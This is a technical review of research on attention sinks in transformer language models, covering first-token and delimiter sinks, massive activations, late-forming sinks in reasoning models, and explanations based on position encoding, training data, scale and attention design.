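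Whether a head attends to these tokens depends on its queries. In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the shared key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the shared key gets the most attention in almost any text. In other heads, the queries are about equally close to both. Sun, Canziani and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional map of one head of each kind, which is weak evidence because such maps distort distances.

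Li and colleagues compared the first token's key with the main direction of each head's query matrix in layer 2 of Llama-2-7B. In heads where the two were closely aligned, the first token received a positive score from nearly every other token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the average scores between ordinary tokens in these layers are mostly negative, so a positive score is enough to dominate. If a period has nearly the same key as the first token, the same heads should attend to it as well.

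### Sinks without massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. Each variant changes one part of the baseline design, so comparing them helps to show which of these steps are necessary. The baseline follows Llama, with SwiGLU blocks and a head dimension of 128.

| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
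|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization on block outputs ("sandwich") | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with input normalization only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| GeLU feed-forward block | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer as feed-forward block | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention layers instead of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
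| Head dimension 64 | 10.3 | 37.7% | 2,112 |
| Head dimension 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| Head dimension 16 | 10.8 | 9.8% | 315 |
| Head dimension 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

Sandwich normalization, which limits how much any block can add to the residual stream, cut the largest activation by 86%, to 520, but barely changed the share of heads with a sink. Because 520 is still large, the stronger evidence that sinks don't need huge activations comes from two other variants that kept their sinks. One had a maximum activation of 92. The other used DynamicTanh, a function that squashes each channel separately and can't turn a few huge values into a sparse vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues say the DynamicTanh model still used the first token as its reference point, but they don't identify how.

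SwiGLU isn't necessary either. Models with GeLU blocks, which don't multiply two dot products, reached nearly the same activation size. Models with linear blocks or only attention layers built up smaller activations gradually over several layers. The quadratic amplifier is therefore one efficient way to produce massive activations, and the one Llama models use.

Head dimension had a much larger effect on sinks. This fits the explanation based on keys, because a head needs enough dimensions to keep the shared key apart from all the others. Smaller heads also reduce the total size of the attention block, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained more models in which the number of heads rose as their dimension fell. With 512 heads of dimension 8, 11.0% had a sink, and with 16 heads of dimension 256, 52.1% did. Part of the difference may come from how well the models learned. The model with 512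 heads had a worse perplexity (10.7), and baseline models trained with poorly chosen learning rates also had fewer sinks.

These results are consistent with the experiment by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues in which removing the massive activations from LLaMA3 8B also removed its first-token sink. That model had learned to form sinks only through massive activations, whereas a model trained without them can learn another way.

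They do count against Shi and colleagues' broader conclusion that sinks result from massive activations, as does one of the team's own observations. In Qwen3-4B, a sink is already visible in the attention of layer 7, which runs before the feed-forward block that creates the massive activations. Shi and colleagues attribute this sink to a fixed direction that the first token's vector had already acquired. If they are right, the direction was enough to attract attention before the vector became large.

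Sun, Canziani and colleagues don't report whether any of the trained models had delimiter sinks, and their metric doesn't separate these from first-token sinks. They count a head as having a sink if any token in the first half of a 64-token text has a sink score above 0.3, so a head with a first-token sink counts whether or not it also attends to a period. The score also divides by the full length of the text. A period at position 32 can receive attention from only 33 tokens, including itself, so it would need an average weight above 0.58 from them to pass the threshold.

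### Other routes to a delimiter sink

Delimiter sinks can apparently also form without an earlier feed-forward block amplifying them. Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a toy task in which the next token depends only on the current one, except after certain trigger tokens, where the model has to copy an earlier token. When the training data had no start token, delimiters and trigger tokens seemed to become sinks, while the first token didn't. The model has no feed-forward block before its attention layer, so it must have learned to attend to these tokens directly from their embeddings.

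Even the first-token sink can form differently in different models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2-style models to a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward block's response to the position encoding, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or relocated the sink. Llama models don't have GPT-2's learned position vectors, so their sinks must have a different source.

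*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) comes closest to directly checking tokens like delimiters for massive activations. It examines boundary tokens while looking for the cause of large prediction errors in Llama-3.2-3B. These tokens received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention as content tokens, but their median magnitude in the channels that carry massive activations was 0.71, compared with 0.73 for content tokens. No separate group of boundary tokens had much larger values.

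Those boundary tokens therefore attracted their extra attention without the amplifier, which shows that a delimiter can attract more attention than ordinary words without massive activations. The effect is mild, since a factor of 1.7 is far below what the first token usually receives, and the Llama 3.1 models tested so far also seem to lack the strong delimiter sinks found in LLaMA2-7B. The result doesn't settle whether the amplifier explains those stronger sinks.

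## Do all delimiter sinks behave like the first-token sink?

Some delimiter sinks behave like the first-token sink from the early layers on, while others look like ordinary tokens until about halfway through the network. In the text that Wong and colleagues ran through LLaMA2-7B-Chat, for example, the 11th token, probably the first period or newline, became a sink at the same early layer as the first token and remained one for as many layers.

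DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ("DeepSeek-14B"), a reasoning model with 48 layers, has early sinks on the BOS token and the two chat-template tokens after it. It also developed late-forming sinks in one long text, where the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 looked ordinary up to layer 22 and then became sinks. The evidence on late-forming sinks comes mainly from Wong and colleagues.

### How common are late-forming sinks?

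Wong and colleagues had three reasoning models write reasoning traces, the long working that comes before an answer, for problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and from MATH, a larger collection. They used these traces to develop their cosine-similarity detector. To count sinks, they fed DeepSeek-14B's traces, 30 from AIME and 500 from MATH, to models from 11 families.

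Because every model read the same text, the counts are comparable. These are the totals for the 500 MATH traces:

| Model | Late-forming sinks, base version | Late-forming sinks, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 1,739 | 1,238 |
| Qwen2-7B | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 114,579 | 82,327 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 258 | 222 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 497 | 309 |

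The number of late-forming sinks varies widely between models. Qwen2-7B had one per 25 traces, Qwen2-Math-7B had 229 per trace, and Qwen3-32B, at the high end, had about 1,100 per trace. The number also depends on the text. Qwen2.5-14B had about one sink for every two MATH traces but about 3 per AIME trace, perhaps because harder problems lead to longer traces.

These tokens are probably not all attention sinks in the usual sense. A query's attention weights sum to one, so a query that sees all 1,100 tokens can give them at most 0.0009 each, on average. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, that is about nine times an even share but far less than a first-token sink usually gets. The detector measures direction, not attention. The detailed attention results come from DeepSeek-14B, where the example trace had only three late-forming sinks.

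### How the two kinds compare

| | Early delimiter sink (LLaMA2-7B) | Late-forming sinks (mainly DeepSeek-14B) |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Same early layer as the first-token sink | Layer 22 of 48 |
| Lifetime | As long as the first-token sink | 2 to 22 layers |
| Strength | Shares most of the attention with the first token | Up to about 0.4 times the BOS token's sink score |
| Length of hidden state | Far above average from the early layers | Ordinary until onset, then close to the BOS token's |
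| Length of keys and values | Well below average | Ordinary until onset, then below average |
| Position | First period or newline | Anywhere in the text |
| Token | Period or newline | Mostly spaces and digits |

**Onset.** Early sinks appeared between layers 1 and 5 in the models tested (apparently counting from zero, so layer 1 would be the second layer). They may be unable to form much sooner. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about 1 billion parameters through training and found no first-token sink heads in the first two layers at any point. The paper suggests that sinks become useful only after at least two layers of attention have mixed information between tokens.

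Late-forming sinks usually start near the middle of the network, at layer 22 in Qwen2.5-14B and layer 38 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. But in the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics models they start at layer 3 or 4. In the base version of Qwen2-Math-1.5B, the reported onset is layer 3 for both the early sinks and 93% of the late-forming ones. If that isn't an error, only lifetime can separate the two kinds in this model.

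**Strength.** A late-forming sink is weak only compared with the BOS token. If every query in a 10,000-token trace spread its attention evenly, the token at position 2,768 would have a sink score of about 0.0002, so a score of 0.02 would be about a hundred times higher than that. The comparison with BOS may also be slightly unfair, because each score averages over all the queries that can see the token. The BOS token's average includes early queries, which have fewer other tokens to attend to. Averaging both scores over the same queries would correct for this.

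When a late-forming sink first appears, its key and value vectors become shorter and closely resemble the BOS token's. Short value vectors limit what the token can pass on. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) studied models trained on artificial tasks. When the task required the model to leave some tokens unchanged, the sink's values collapsed toward zero. When one token had to pass its content to the others, that token also attracted concentrated attention, but its values stayed as large as those of ordinary content. Late-forming sinks look more like the sinks used to leave other tokens unchanged, but length alone can't establish that they serve this purpose, because a short value vector can still carry information.

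**Position.** *Attention Sinks*, a NeurIPS paper, notes that the first token is a sink whatever the prompt, while punctuation sinks depend on the prompt. In LLaMA2-7B, the early delimiter sink falls on the first period or newline. Late-forming sinks follow no comparable rule and can appear thousands of tokens into a text, long after many identical tokens that did not become sinks.

**Token type.** In DeepSeek-14B, 56% of late-forming sinks were bare spaces, and another 23% were the digits "1" and "2". Commas and opening brackets were about 3% each. Qwen2.5-14B was similar, with 75% on spaces and at least 17% on digits. In Qwen3-14B, 20% were newlines, but the four most common digits together made up 32%.

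The spaces may also be connected with numbers. Qwen's tokenizer, which DeepSeek-14B inherited, splits numbers into single digits. It usually attaches a space to the word that follows, but it keeps a space before a number as a separate token. Many of the spaces in the mathematical traces were therefore probably next to digits. Late-forming sinks are clearly not only a punctuation effect, and they may be partly a number effect.

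However, the samples are small. The percentages for DeepSeek-14B could come from as few as 39 tokens, and those for Qwen2.5-14B from as few as 87. The breakdown also doesn't give each token's share of the text. Mathematical working contains many spaces and digits, so they would dominate the breakdown even if sinks fell on uninformative tokens at random.

### How an ordinary token becomes a sink at layer 22

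In DeepSeek-14B, tokens that become secondary sinks align with the BOS direction in the feed-forward block of layer 22. Wong and colleagues compared the vectors of 75 such tokens from the AIME traces with the BOS token's vector, and found that they had little similarity to the BOS direction before the block and were almost fully aligned with it afterward. The block's output has a norm of roughly 1,000 to 10,000, so adding it to the residual stream turns the hidden state toward the BOS direction.

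To find out what the block responds to, Wong and colleagues collected its inputs for 250 sink tokens and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the orthogonal directions along which the inputs vary most. A few directions accounted for most of the variation. The researchers then fed these directions through the block one at a time, varying the sign and size of each. The leading directions all produced outputs in the direction of the BOS sink.

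They conclude that the block converts "multiple orthogonal directions" into one. Either several independent triggers or a single trigger could produce this result. In the quadratic amplifier described earlier for early sinks, the output has a fixed direction, and the input's alignment with a trigger direction $s$ controls only the output's size. Several orthogonal principal components can each lie partly along $s$, and each would then produce an output in the same direction. If there is only one trigger, the output sizes should scale with the squared alignment with $s$.

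Future sinks already differ from other tokens when they enter the layer-22 block, so that block alone doesn't determine which tokens become sinks. Wong and colleagues compared future sinks with other uninformative tokens, using two-dimensional maps of their hidden states and block outputs. The two groups overlapped in the early layers but formed clear, separate clusters by layer 19. Such maps have limits, so layer 19 is only a rough estimate of where the groups separate.

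The stronger evidence comes from an intervention on tokens that would normally become sinks. At each layer from 1 to 22, the intervention replaced either the token's hidden state, its attention output or its feed-forward output with the average for non-sink tokens. Replacements at early layers often prevented the sink from forming, and those at later layers did so more reliably.

Wong and colleagues take this as evidence that the layers before layer 22 mostly determine which tokens will become sinks. The high success rate of late replacements partly results from the test's design, since replacing the whole hidden state just before the block leaves nothing of the original token for the block to respond to. The failures after early replacements are more informative, because later layers must have restored whatever marked the token as a future sink, either from the parts that remained or from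 the surrounding text. Whether a token becomes a sink therefore seems to be determined gradually rather than fixed at the start by the token's identity.

The experiment shows that the replaced activity was often necessary for the sink. Testing whether it is also sufficient would require copying a future sink's state into an ordinary token and checking whether that token becomes a sink.

Early and late-forming sinks end up in nearly the same state, but they probably reach it in different ways. The main explanation for early sinks is that they attend almost entirely to themselves in the first layers. This is much harder for a token with more than a thousand others before it, and it wouldn't explain why that token looks ordinary for more than 20 layers before becoming a sink. It is not known why these particular spaces and digits become sinks.

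### Sink levels

Wong and colleagues group sinks by the layer where they start and the number of layers they last, and call each combination a "sink level". They identify three levels in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and six in Qwen3-14B.

They report that larger models generally have fewer and more distinct levels. Onset layers only partly fit this pattern. At least 98% of late-forming sinks start in a single layer in Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, while the most common layer in Qwen2-Math-7B accounts for only 31%. But the sinks in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B all start in layer 4, so onset layers don't become steadily more concentrated with size.

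Within DeepSeek-14B, the levels differ mainly in lifetime, which depends on the length of the layer-22 block's output vector. As this length increases, lifetime rises in steps separated by plateaus. Sink scores also rise, and the ratio of a late-forming sink's score to the BOS token's score grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the length, most steeply at layer 33.

Part of the link with lifetime follows from the way the detector works. Suppose a token's hidden state has a component of length $a$ along the sink direction and a component of length $b$ at right angles to it. Its cosine similarity to that direction is

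$$\cos\theta = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

The similarity falls below 0.95 when $b$ exceeds about a third of $a$. A sink with $a = 1{,}000$ ends once later blocks have brought $b$ to 329, whereas one with $a = 10{,}000$ lasts until $b$ reaches 3,290. If later blocks add similar amounts to both, the sink with the larger $a$ lasts for more layers. This doesn't explain the plateaus, which may occur because a few later blocks cancel the sink component, so many sinks end at the same layers.

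The hidden state's length is linked to sink scores even though RMSNorm removes that length before the model computes keys, because a longer sink component makes the ordinary component a smaller share of the normalized vector. With $b = 300$, the ordinary component makes up 29% of the normalized vector's length when $a$ is 1,000, but only 3% when $a$ is 10,000. The longer vector therefore produces a key closer to the BOS token's.

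According to the abstract, the length of the output "determines" the sink score, but the evidence is a correlation across tokens. A direct test would be to scale the layer-22 block's output for a single token and measure how much attention that token then receives.

A sink that starts at layer 22 and lasts the maximum of 22 layers disappears close to the end of a 48-layer model. Models usually cancel the first token's massive activations near the end too, so the longest-lived late-forming sinks may differ from early ones mainly in when they start.

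### Do they compensate for a weaker first-token sink?

The first-token sink's strength varies with depth. In DeepSeek-14B, the BOS token's sink score declines toward the middle layers and then rises, and late-forming sinks appear around its lowest point. Wong and colleagues suggest that these sinks may compensate for the decline, although in their abstract they report only that the two coincide.

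Late-forming sinks can't have caused the earlier decline by drawing attention away from BOS, because they didn't exist yet in those layers.

Ran-Milo also argues on theoretical grounds that if training penalized attention to BOS, a model might compensate by creating an equivalent sink at another position, head or layer. This prediction is about training, though, and a deeper model could be consistent with his proof while having a strong BOS sink in the early layers and no replacement in the middle layers.

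The main problem for the compensation claim is that late-forming sinks are often missing. Attention is causal, so in the DeepSeek-14B example no token before position 1,120 could attend to one. Qwen2.5-14B had 258 late-forming sinks across the 500 MATH traces, so at least 242 traces had none. For QwQ-32B, at least 384 traces had none. If the BOS sink weakens in these models as it does in DeepSeek-14B, they process much of their text without this compensation.

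The dip could instead occur because more tokens are relevant to heads in the middle layers, which leaves less surplus attention for any sink. In that case, late-forming sinks might have a separate cause.

Existing methods could test whether late-forming sinks compensate for BOS. If they do, the dip should be deeper in texts with these sinks than in texts without them, unless the surplus goes elsewhere. Another test would use the replacement experiment to keep these sinks from forming and check whether BOS receives their share of attention. If ordinary tokens received it instead, the sinks would not be substitutes for BOS in any simple sense.

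### Do they support reasoning?

Wong and colleagues also suggest that late-forming sinks help models reason. Their main evidence is that the Qwen2 models trained further on mathematics had far more of these sinks than the general versions.

The differences are too large to dismiss as noise, but the mathematics models had both different training and a different rotary base, the constant that sets how fast queries and keys rotate with position. All the counts also come from mathematical text. Wong and colleagues say that late-forming sinks also appear in text that no model wrote, but a link to reasoning would be more convincing if the sinks were rarer in, say, news articles of the same length.

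They further report that extensive training on reasoning after the main training phase makes the sinks stronger. The counts mostly point the other way:

- **QwQ-32B.** Its developers built this reasoning model on Qwen2.5-32B. It had 116 late-forming sinks in the 500 traces, compared with 497 in the base model and 309 in the instruction-tuned version.
- **Phi-4.** The standard version had one late-forming sink in every text, but the reasoning version had none.
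- **DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B.** This reasoning model had none in the 30 AIME traces, just like the Llama-3.1-8B models that weren't trained for reasoning.

Qwen3-32B is also a reasoning model, and its 1,100 sinks per trace fit the claim better. "Stronger" could also refer to the attention each sink receives, which a count doesn't measure. But the Phi-4 and Llama results show that a model can produce or process long chains of reasoning without the detector finding any late-forming sinks.

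A more direct test would be to suppress these sinks in a model that has many and measure whether it solves fewer problems. Wong and colleagues used their replacement method only to study how the sinks form, and they left open the effect on generated text and performance.

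## Why do some models form delimiter sinks and others not?

Researchers have proposed several causes, but none fits every model. LLaMA2 is useful for testing them because Meta trained its three sizes on the same mix of data, with the same tokenizer and position encoding. The 13B model has a sink only on the first token, the 7B model also has one on the first period or newline, and the 70B model has sinks on the first token and several delimiters. Factors that all three models share can't explain this difference on their own.

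### An available first token

When nothing in the input is relevant to an attention head, one token is enough to absorb its surplus attention. If the first token can do this, a delimiter sink is redundant, so delimiters might become sinks only when a model has no usable first token.

Oh and colleagues ran "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." through a range of models, placing a BOS token at different positions in the text. The table lists the tokens that had massive activations in a middle layer.

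| Model | No BOS | BOS at the start | BOS after the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | First word, first period | BOS, first period | First word, first period |
| LLaMA2-13B, Phi-3 | First word | BOS | First word |
| Llama-3-8B | First word | BOS | First word, BOS |
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B | First period | BOS | First period, BOS |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | None | BOS | BOS |
| Gemma-2 27B | None | BOS | None |

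Mistral-7B fits the idea best. Without a BOS token, the period is its only sink because the first word doesn't become one, although Sun, Chen and colleagues had found massive activations on Mistral's first token as well. When the text starts with BOS, the period loses its massive activations. A BOS token at the start of the texts could therefore also explain why Mathstral has a single early sink.

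The period's massive activations in the last column are uninformative, because attention is causal and a BOS token placed after the period can't affect them. But in Mistral, the late BOS token still becomes a sink even though the period already is one. An earlier period therefore doesn't suppress BOS the way an earlier BOS token suppresses the period, so even in this model the first available sink doesn't always prevent others.

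The lack of a first-token sink is neither necessary nor sufficient for a delimiter sink. In LLaMA2-7B, the period remains a sink even with BOS in place. Without BOS, Gemma-2 2B and 9B have no first-token sink, but the period doesn't become a sink either, and attention goes mostly to recent tokens. These results come from one sentence per model and might differ for longer texts.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* how training can leave a model unable to use an ordinary first word as a sink. They trained Llama-style models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens. Developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into fixed-length sequences, so a training sequence can begin mid-document. Models trained this way had a first-token sink in 65% of heads, whether or not the test text opened with the special token that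 marks document boundaries.

Other models, which saw a BOS token at the start of every training sequence, had a first-token sink in 90.8% of heads. When Barbero and colleagues removed BOS from the test text, the share fell to 0.05% and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 (a perplexity increase from about 15 to about 1,900). The same happened when each token could attend only to BOS and to its own document.

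A model trained only on sequences that start with BOS can tie its sink to that token and never learn to form one on an ordinary word. Gemma-2 behaves as if it had tied its sink to BOS. A model often trained on sequences without BOS needs a sink that works for any first token.

Barbero and colleagues measured attention only to the first position, so their results can't show whether a period took over when BOS was missing, as it does in Mistral-7B. If one did, it was a poor substitute, given the loss. Computing sink scores for every position in the same models would show whether this happened, and would take little compute.

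### Code in the training data

Guo and colleagues propose that the amount of code in the training data decides whether delimiters become sinks. In prose, a period tells a model little about what comes next. In code, a period can separate an object from its method, and a newline can end a statement. If only tokens that lack meaning in almost every context become sinks, a model trained on enough code should stop using delimiters for this. They offer this as a possible explanation and haven't tested it. Their estimates of the code in three training sets are:

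| Model | Code tokens in training | Sinks on prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | At most 0.16 trillion (8% of 2 trillion) | First token and first delimiter |
| OLMo-7B | About 0.41 trillion | First token and first delimiter |
| Llama 3.1 | About 2.6 trillion (17% of 15.6 trillion) | First token only |

The order is right, but it comes from only three models, which differ in much besides code. The entry for Llama 2 describes only the 7B model. The 13B model was trained on the same code and has no delimiter sink. The result for Llama 3.1 held across 128 Wikipedia excerpts, but each was only eight tokens long, so many probably contained no period. Wong and colleagues' results on long mathematical texts are better evidence for a single early sink in Llama 3.1.

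Another possible explanation for OLMo's delimiter sinks is that it was trained without a BOS token. When Guo and colleagues trained their one-layer toy model without one, delimiters also seemed to become sinks. In OLMo, heads split their attention between the first token and the first delimiter even when the summer-and-winter sentences were scrambled, so the delimiter's role doesn't depend on its place in a grammatical sentence. But this result fits either explanation, since a missing BOS token and a lack of code could each lead a model to rely on periods themselves.

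A finding in Llama 2 7B supports part of the argument. A head in layer 16 attends mostly to sinks when the text comes from Wikipedia, but not when it is code from GitHub. Setting the head's output to zero clearly worsens predictions on code but has little effect on Wikipedia text. So the amount of surplus attention depends on the kind of text. But another head in the same layer shows the reverse pattern, and neither result shows that code changes what a model does with periods.

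A result from Llama 3.1 itself is weak evidence against this explanation. Guo and colleagues examined a first-layer head in the 8B model that already has a BOS sink. In their example, the delimiters had keys more similar to the BOS key than the other tokens did, and shorter value vectors than ordinary words. In this head at least, training on so much code did not stop delimiters from resembling BOS. Whatever prevents a full delimiter sink seems to act in later layers or to depend on BOS being present.

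Code Llama comes closest to a natural experiment, because Meta made it by training Llama 2 further on large amounts of code. If code removes delimiter sinks, the 7B version should have lost the one it inherited, but it still had a second early sink in most texts. This evidence against the hypothesis isn't decisive, because the second sink may not be a delimiter, and a model may keep a sink that it would not have formed if it had seen more code from the start.

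Oh and colleagues note that Llama versions trained on different data depend on massive activations in similar ways, and infer that the data have little effect on whether these activations emerge. This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' hypothesis, which is about which tokens get them. Training two small models that differ only in the share of code in their data would be a proper test of that hypothesis. Models the size of Barbero and colleagues' would be enough if the test covered periods and newlines as well as the first token.

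### Position encoding

Most current models use rotary position embedding. It treats each query and key as a set of two-channel pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $n$ of a head with $d$ dimensions turns by $\omega_n$ radians per token:

$$\omega_n = b^{-2n/d}$$

Here $b$ is the rotary base and $n$ runs from 0 to $d/2-1$. A larger base slows the rotation of every pair except the first, and developers often increase it so that a model can handle longer texts.

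Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, link this rotation to the number of sinks. The model doesn't rotate the first token, because it is at position 0. They argue that this gives the token a privileged status, which training turns into a single dominant sink that serves as a fixed reference point for the other tokens. Slower rotation makes the angles between tokens more uniform and weakens the first token's advantage, so several tokens can serve as reference points.

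According to Ruscio and colleagues, models with standard rotation, including LLaMA 3.1, Mistral and Gemma, put 30–40% of attention on BOS. Models with slower rotation, such as Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2, give 10–15% to each of several tokens, which can include commas and articles.

There is a mathematical problem with the first step. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the score between a query $q$ at position $i$ and a key $k$ at position $j$ is

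$$(R_i q)\cdot(R_j k) = q\cdot(R_{j-i}\,k)$$

With rotary position encoding, position affects attention scores only through the distance between two tokens. Adding 100 to every position would rotate the first token like any other but leave all the scores unchanged, so having no rotation can't be an advantage in itself. The first token differs from the others in that it attends only to itself and all later tokens can attend to it. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* points out that first-token sinks also form in models with no position encoding, so rotation isn't necessary for a sink either.

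Rotation speed could still matter, but perhaps in the opposite direction. In a head with 128 dimensions and a base of 10,000, even the slowest pair of channels turns by 66 degrees over a distance of 10,000 tokens. If a query and the first token's key line up perfectly before rotation, this reduces the pair's contribution to the score by 60%. With a base of 1,000,000, the pair turns by less than one degree. Slower rotation should therefore make it easier to attend to a distant first token, and faster rotation should make nearby sinks more useful.

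Wong and colleagues list the base of every model in which they counted late-forming sinks. A selection of their counts for the 500 MATH traces supports neither prediction:

| Model | Rotary base | Late-forming sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B and 13B | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Mathstral-7B | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,000,000 | 203,789 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 0 |
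| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 10,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 10,000 | 5,807 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10,000 | 149,922 |

The largest and smallest counts each occur at both ends of the range. Llama 3.1 is an especially awkward case for Ruscio and colleagues, because they present it as a standard case with a single sink, but its base is 50 times the usual 10,000. Wong and colleagues consider their results for Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ consistent with the argument, but they say it is an open question why Code Llama and other models with large bases lack late-forming sinks.

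The cleanest comparison is between versions of Qwen3-4B. The original has a base of 1,000,000 and 692 late-forming sinks, while two later versions with a base of 5,000,000 have 645 and 623. The later versions also differ in training, but the fivefold increase in the base did not come with more sinks.

These counts cover mostly spaces and digits, so they provide little evidence about periods. For early delimiter sinks, Code Llama is again the best available case. Meta raised its base from Llama 2's 10,000 to 1,000,000, and both sizes still had about as many early sinks as the Llama 2 results would lead us to expect. Llama 2's three sizes also differ in their sinks, even though they share one base.

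The type of position encoding may matter more than how fast it rotates. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding, instead of using rotation. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* measured how this affects the sink in the 124-million-parameter model, using 300 inputs of 40 tokens each from movie reviews, mathematics problems and code. Without any intervention, tokens in the second half of the input gave the first position an average weight of 0.563, compared with about 0.034 if attention were split evenly.

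| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.017 |
| All position vectors removed | 0.099 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |

In GPT-2, changing the first token has almost no effect on the sink, but replacing that token's position vector removes the sink completely. A period in the middle of a text never receives that vector, so it can't become a sink this way. That fits the finding by Sun, Chen and colleagues that GPT-2 has massive activations only on its first token. In Llama models, by contrast, a sink can form on any token that attends mostly to itself, including delimiters.

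Learned position vectors don't always rule out delimiter sinks, though. BERT uses learned position vectors, and some of its heads still attend heavily to periods and commas. BERT also reads in both directions, so its first token has no visibility advantage over a period.

### Mathematical training and scale

Qwen2-Math-7B had far more late-forming sinks than Qwen2-7B in the MATH traces. The same was true in the 30 AIME traces, where Qwen2-7B had 7 and Qwen2-Math-7B had 68,709. Qwen2-Math-7B also has a rotary base of 10,000 instead of 1,000,000, so this comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of position encoding.

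DeepSeek made its distilled 1.5B and 7B models by training Qwen2.5-Math models on reasoning traces, and left the RoPE base at 10,000. The number of late-forming sinks fell by 96% in the 7B model, from 149,922 to 5,807, and from 6,667 to zero in the 1.5B model. Training alone can therefore greatly change the number of these sinks. Because this training was on reasoning, much of it mathematical, the drop is hard to reconcile with Wong and colleagues' suggestion that the sinks arise to support reasoning.

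Text length is another possible explanation. According to their configuration files, the Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math models handle at most 4,096 tokens, and some of the AIME traces are more than twice that long. The detector may have found sinks in stretches of text where these models no longer worked properly. Consistent with this, Qwen2-Math-7B had 229 late-forming sinks per MATH trace and 2,290 per AIME trace, a tenfold increase. Qwen3-32B, which handles much longer texts, went from 408 to 1,124 on the same traces, less than a threefold increase. DeepSeek's training on long traces would also explain why its versions have so few.

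This is an inference, easily checked by counting only the sinks in the first 4,096 tokens. It can't account for Qwen3-32B, which has hundreds of sinks per trace and doesn't exceed its limit on the shorter texts.

For models of that kind, size is the more obvious candidate. The number of late-forming sinks in the 500 traces rises with each step in size in both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3:

| Parameters | Qwen2.5 (base versions) | Qwen3 |
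|---|---|---|
| 1.5–1.7 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 4 billion | – | 692 |
| 7–8 billion | 64 | 829 |
| 14 billion | 258 | 37,349 |
| 32 billion | 497 | 203,789 |

Model size alone can't explain the difference, since Qwen3-32B has about 400 times as many sinks as Qwen2.5-32B, which is the same size. The smaller models outside the Qwen family vary too little in size to show whether the trend is general.

First-token sinks also become more common in larger models. Barbero and colleagues found that the share of heads in Llama 3.1 giving BOS an average weight of at least 0.8 was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. In their view, sinks keep tokens from mixing too much information. Every attention layer blends the tokens' vectors, and if every head did this in a deep model, the vectors would become too similar to tell apart. Larger models have more layers and heads, so more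 of those heads need to stay inactive.

This argument explains stronger sinks but not delimiter sinks. A sink at the start of a text can limit mixing for every later token, while a sink on a period can do this only for the tokens after the period, so Barbero and colleagues expect sinks to form at the first position. LLaMA2-13B has no delimiter sinks, but it should have at least as many as the 7B model if larger models just needed more sink capacity at any position.

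The difference between those two models could partly be due to chance. Each started from its own random weights, and if a period and a BOS token work almost equally well as sinks, small differences early in training might decide whether a model learns to use both. Training several copies of one model from different random weights would show how much of the variation comes from chance.

### Attention designs that reduce the need for a sink

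The explanations so far assume ordinary softmax attention, in which a head's attention weights for each token must sum to one. Some newer designs relax this requirement or make it harmless.

A gated head multiplies its output by a learned gate $g_i$, with values between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token:

$$o_i = g_i \odot \sum_{j\le i} A_{i,j}\,v_j$$

When its gate is near zero, a head outputs almost nothing whatever it attends to, so it no longer needs to attend to a token whose value vector has a small norm to achieve this.

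A learned sink logit gives each head an extra score $c$ that belongs to no token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, use this design:

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{e^{c} + \sum_{m=1}^{i} e^{s_{i,m}}}$$

In the earlier example with 999 keys that score 0, setting $c$ to 7 would absorb the same 52% of the attention as the key that scored 7, without assigning any of it to a token.

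Hybrid models replace softmax attention in most layers with linear attention, which summarizes earlier text in a fixed-size memory and doesn't require attention weights to sum to one. The remaining softmax layers can still form sinks. Comparisons with older models can be hard to interpret because developers often change several things at once. Qwen3-Next, for example, combines linear attention with gated softmax attention.

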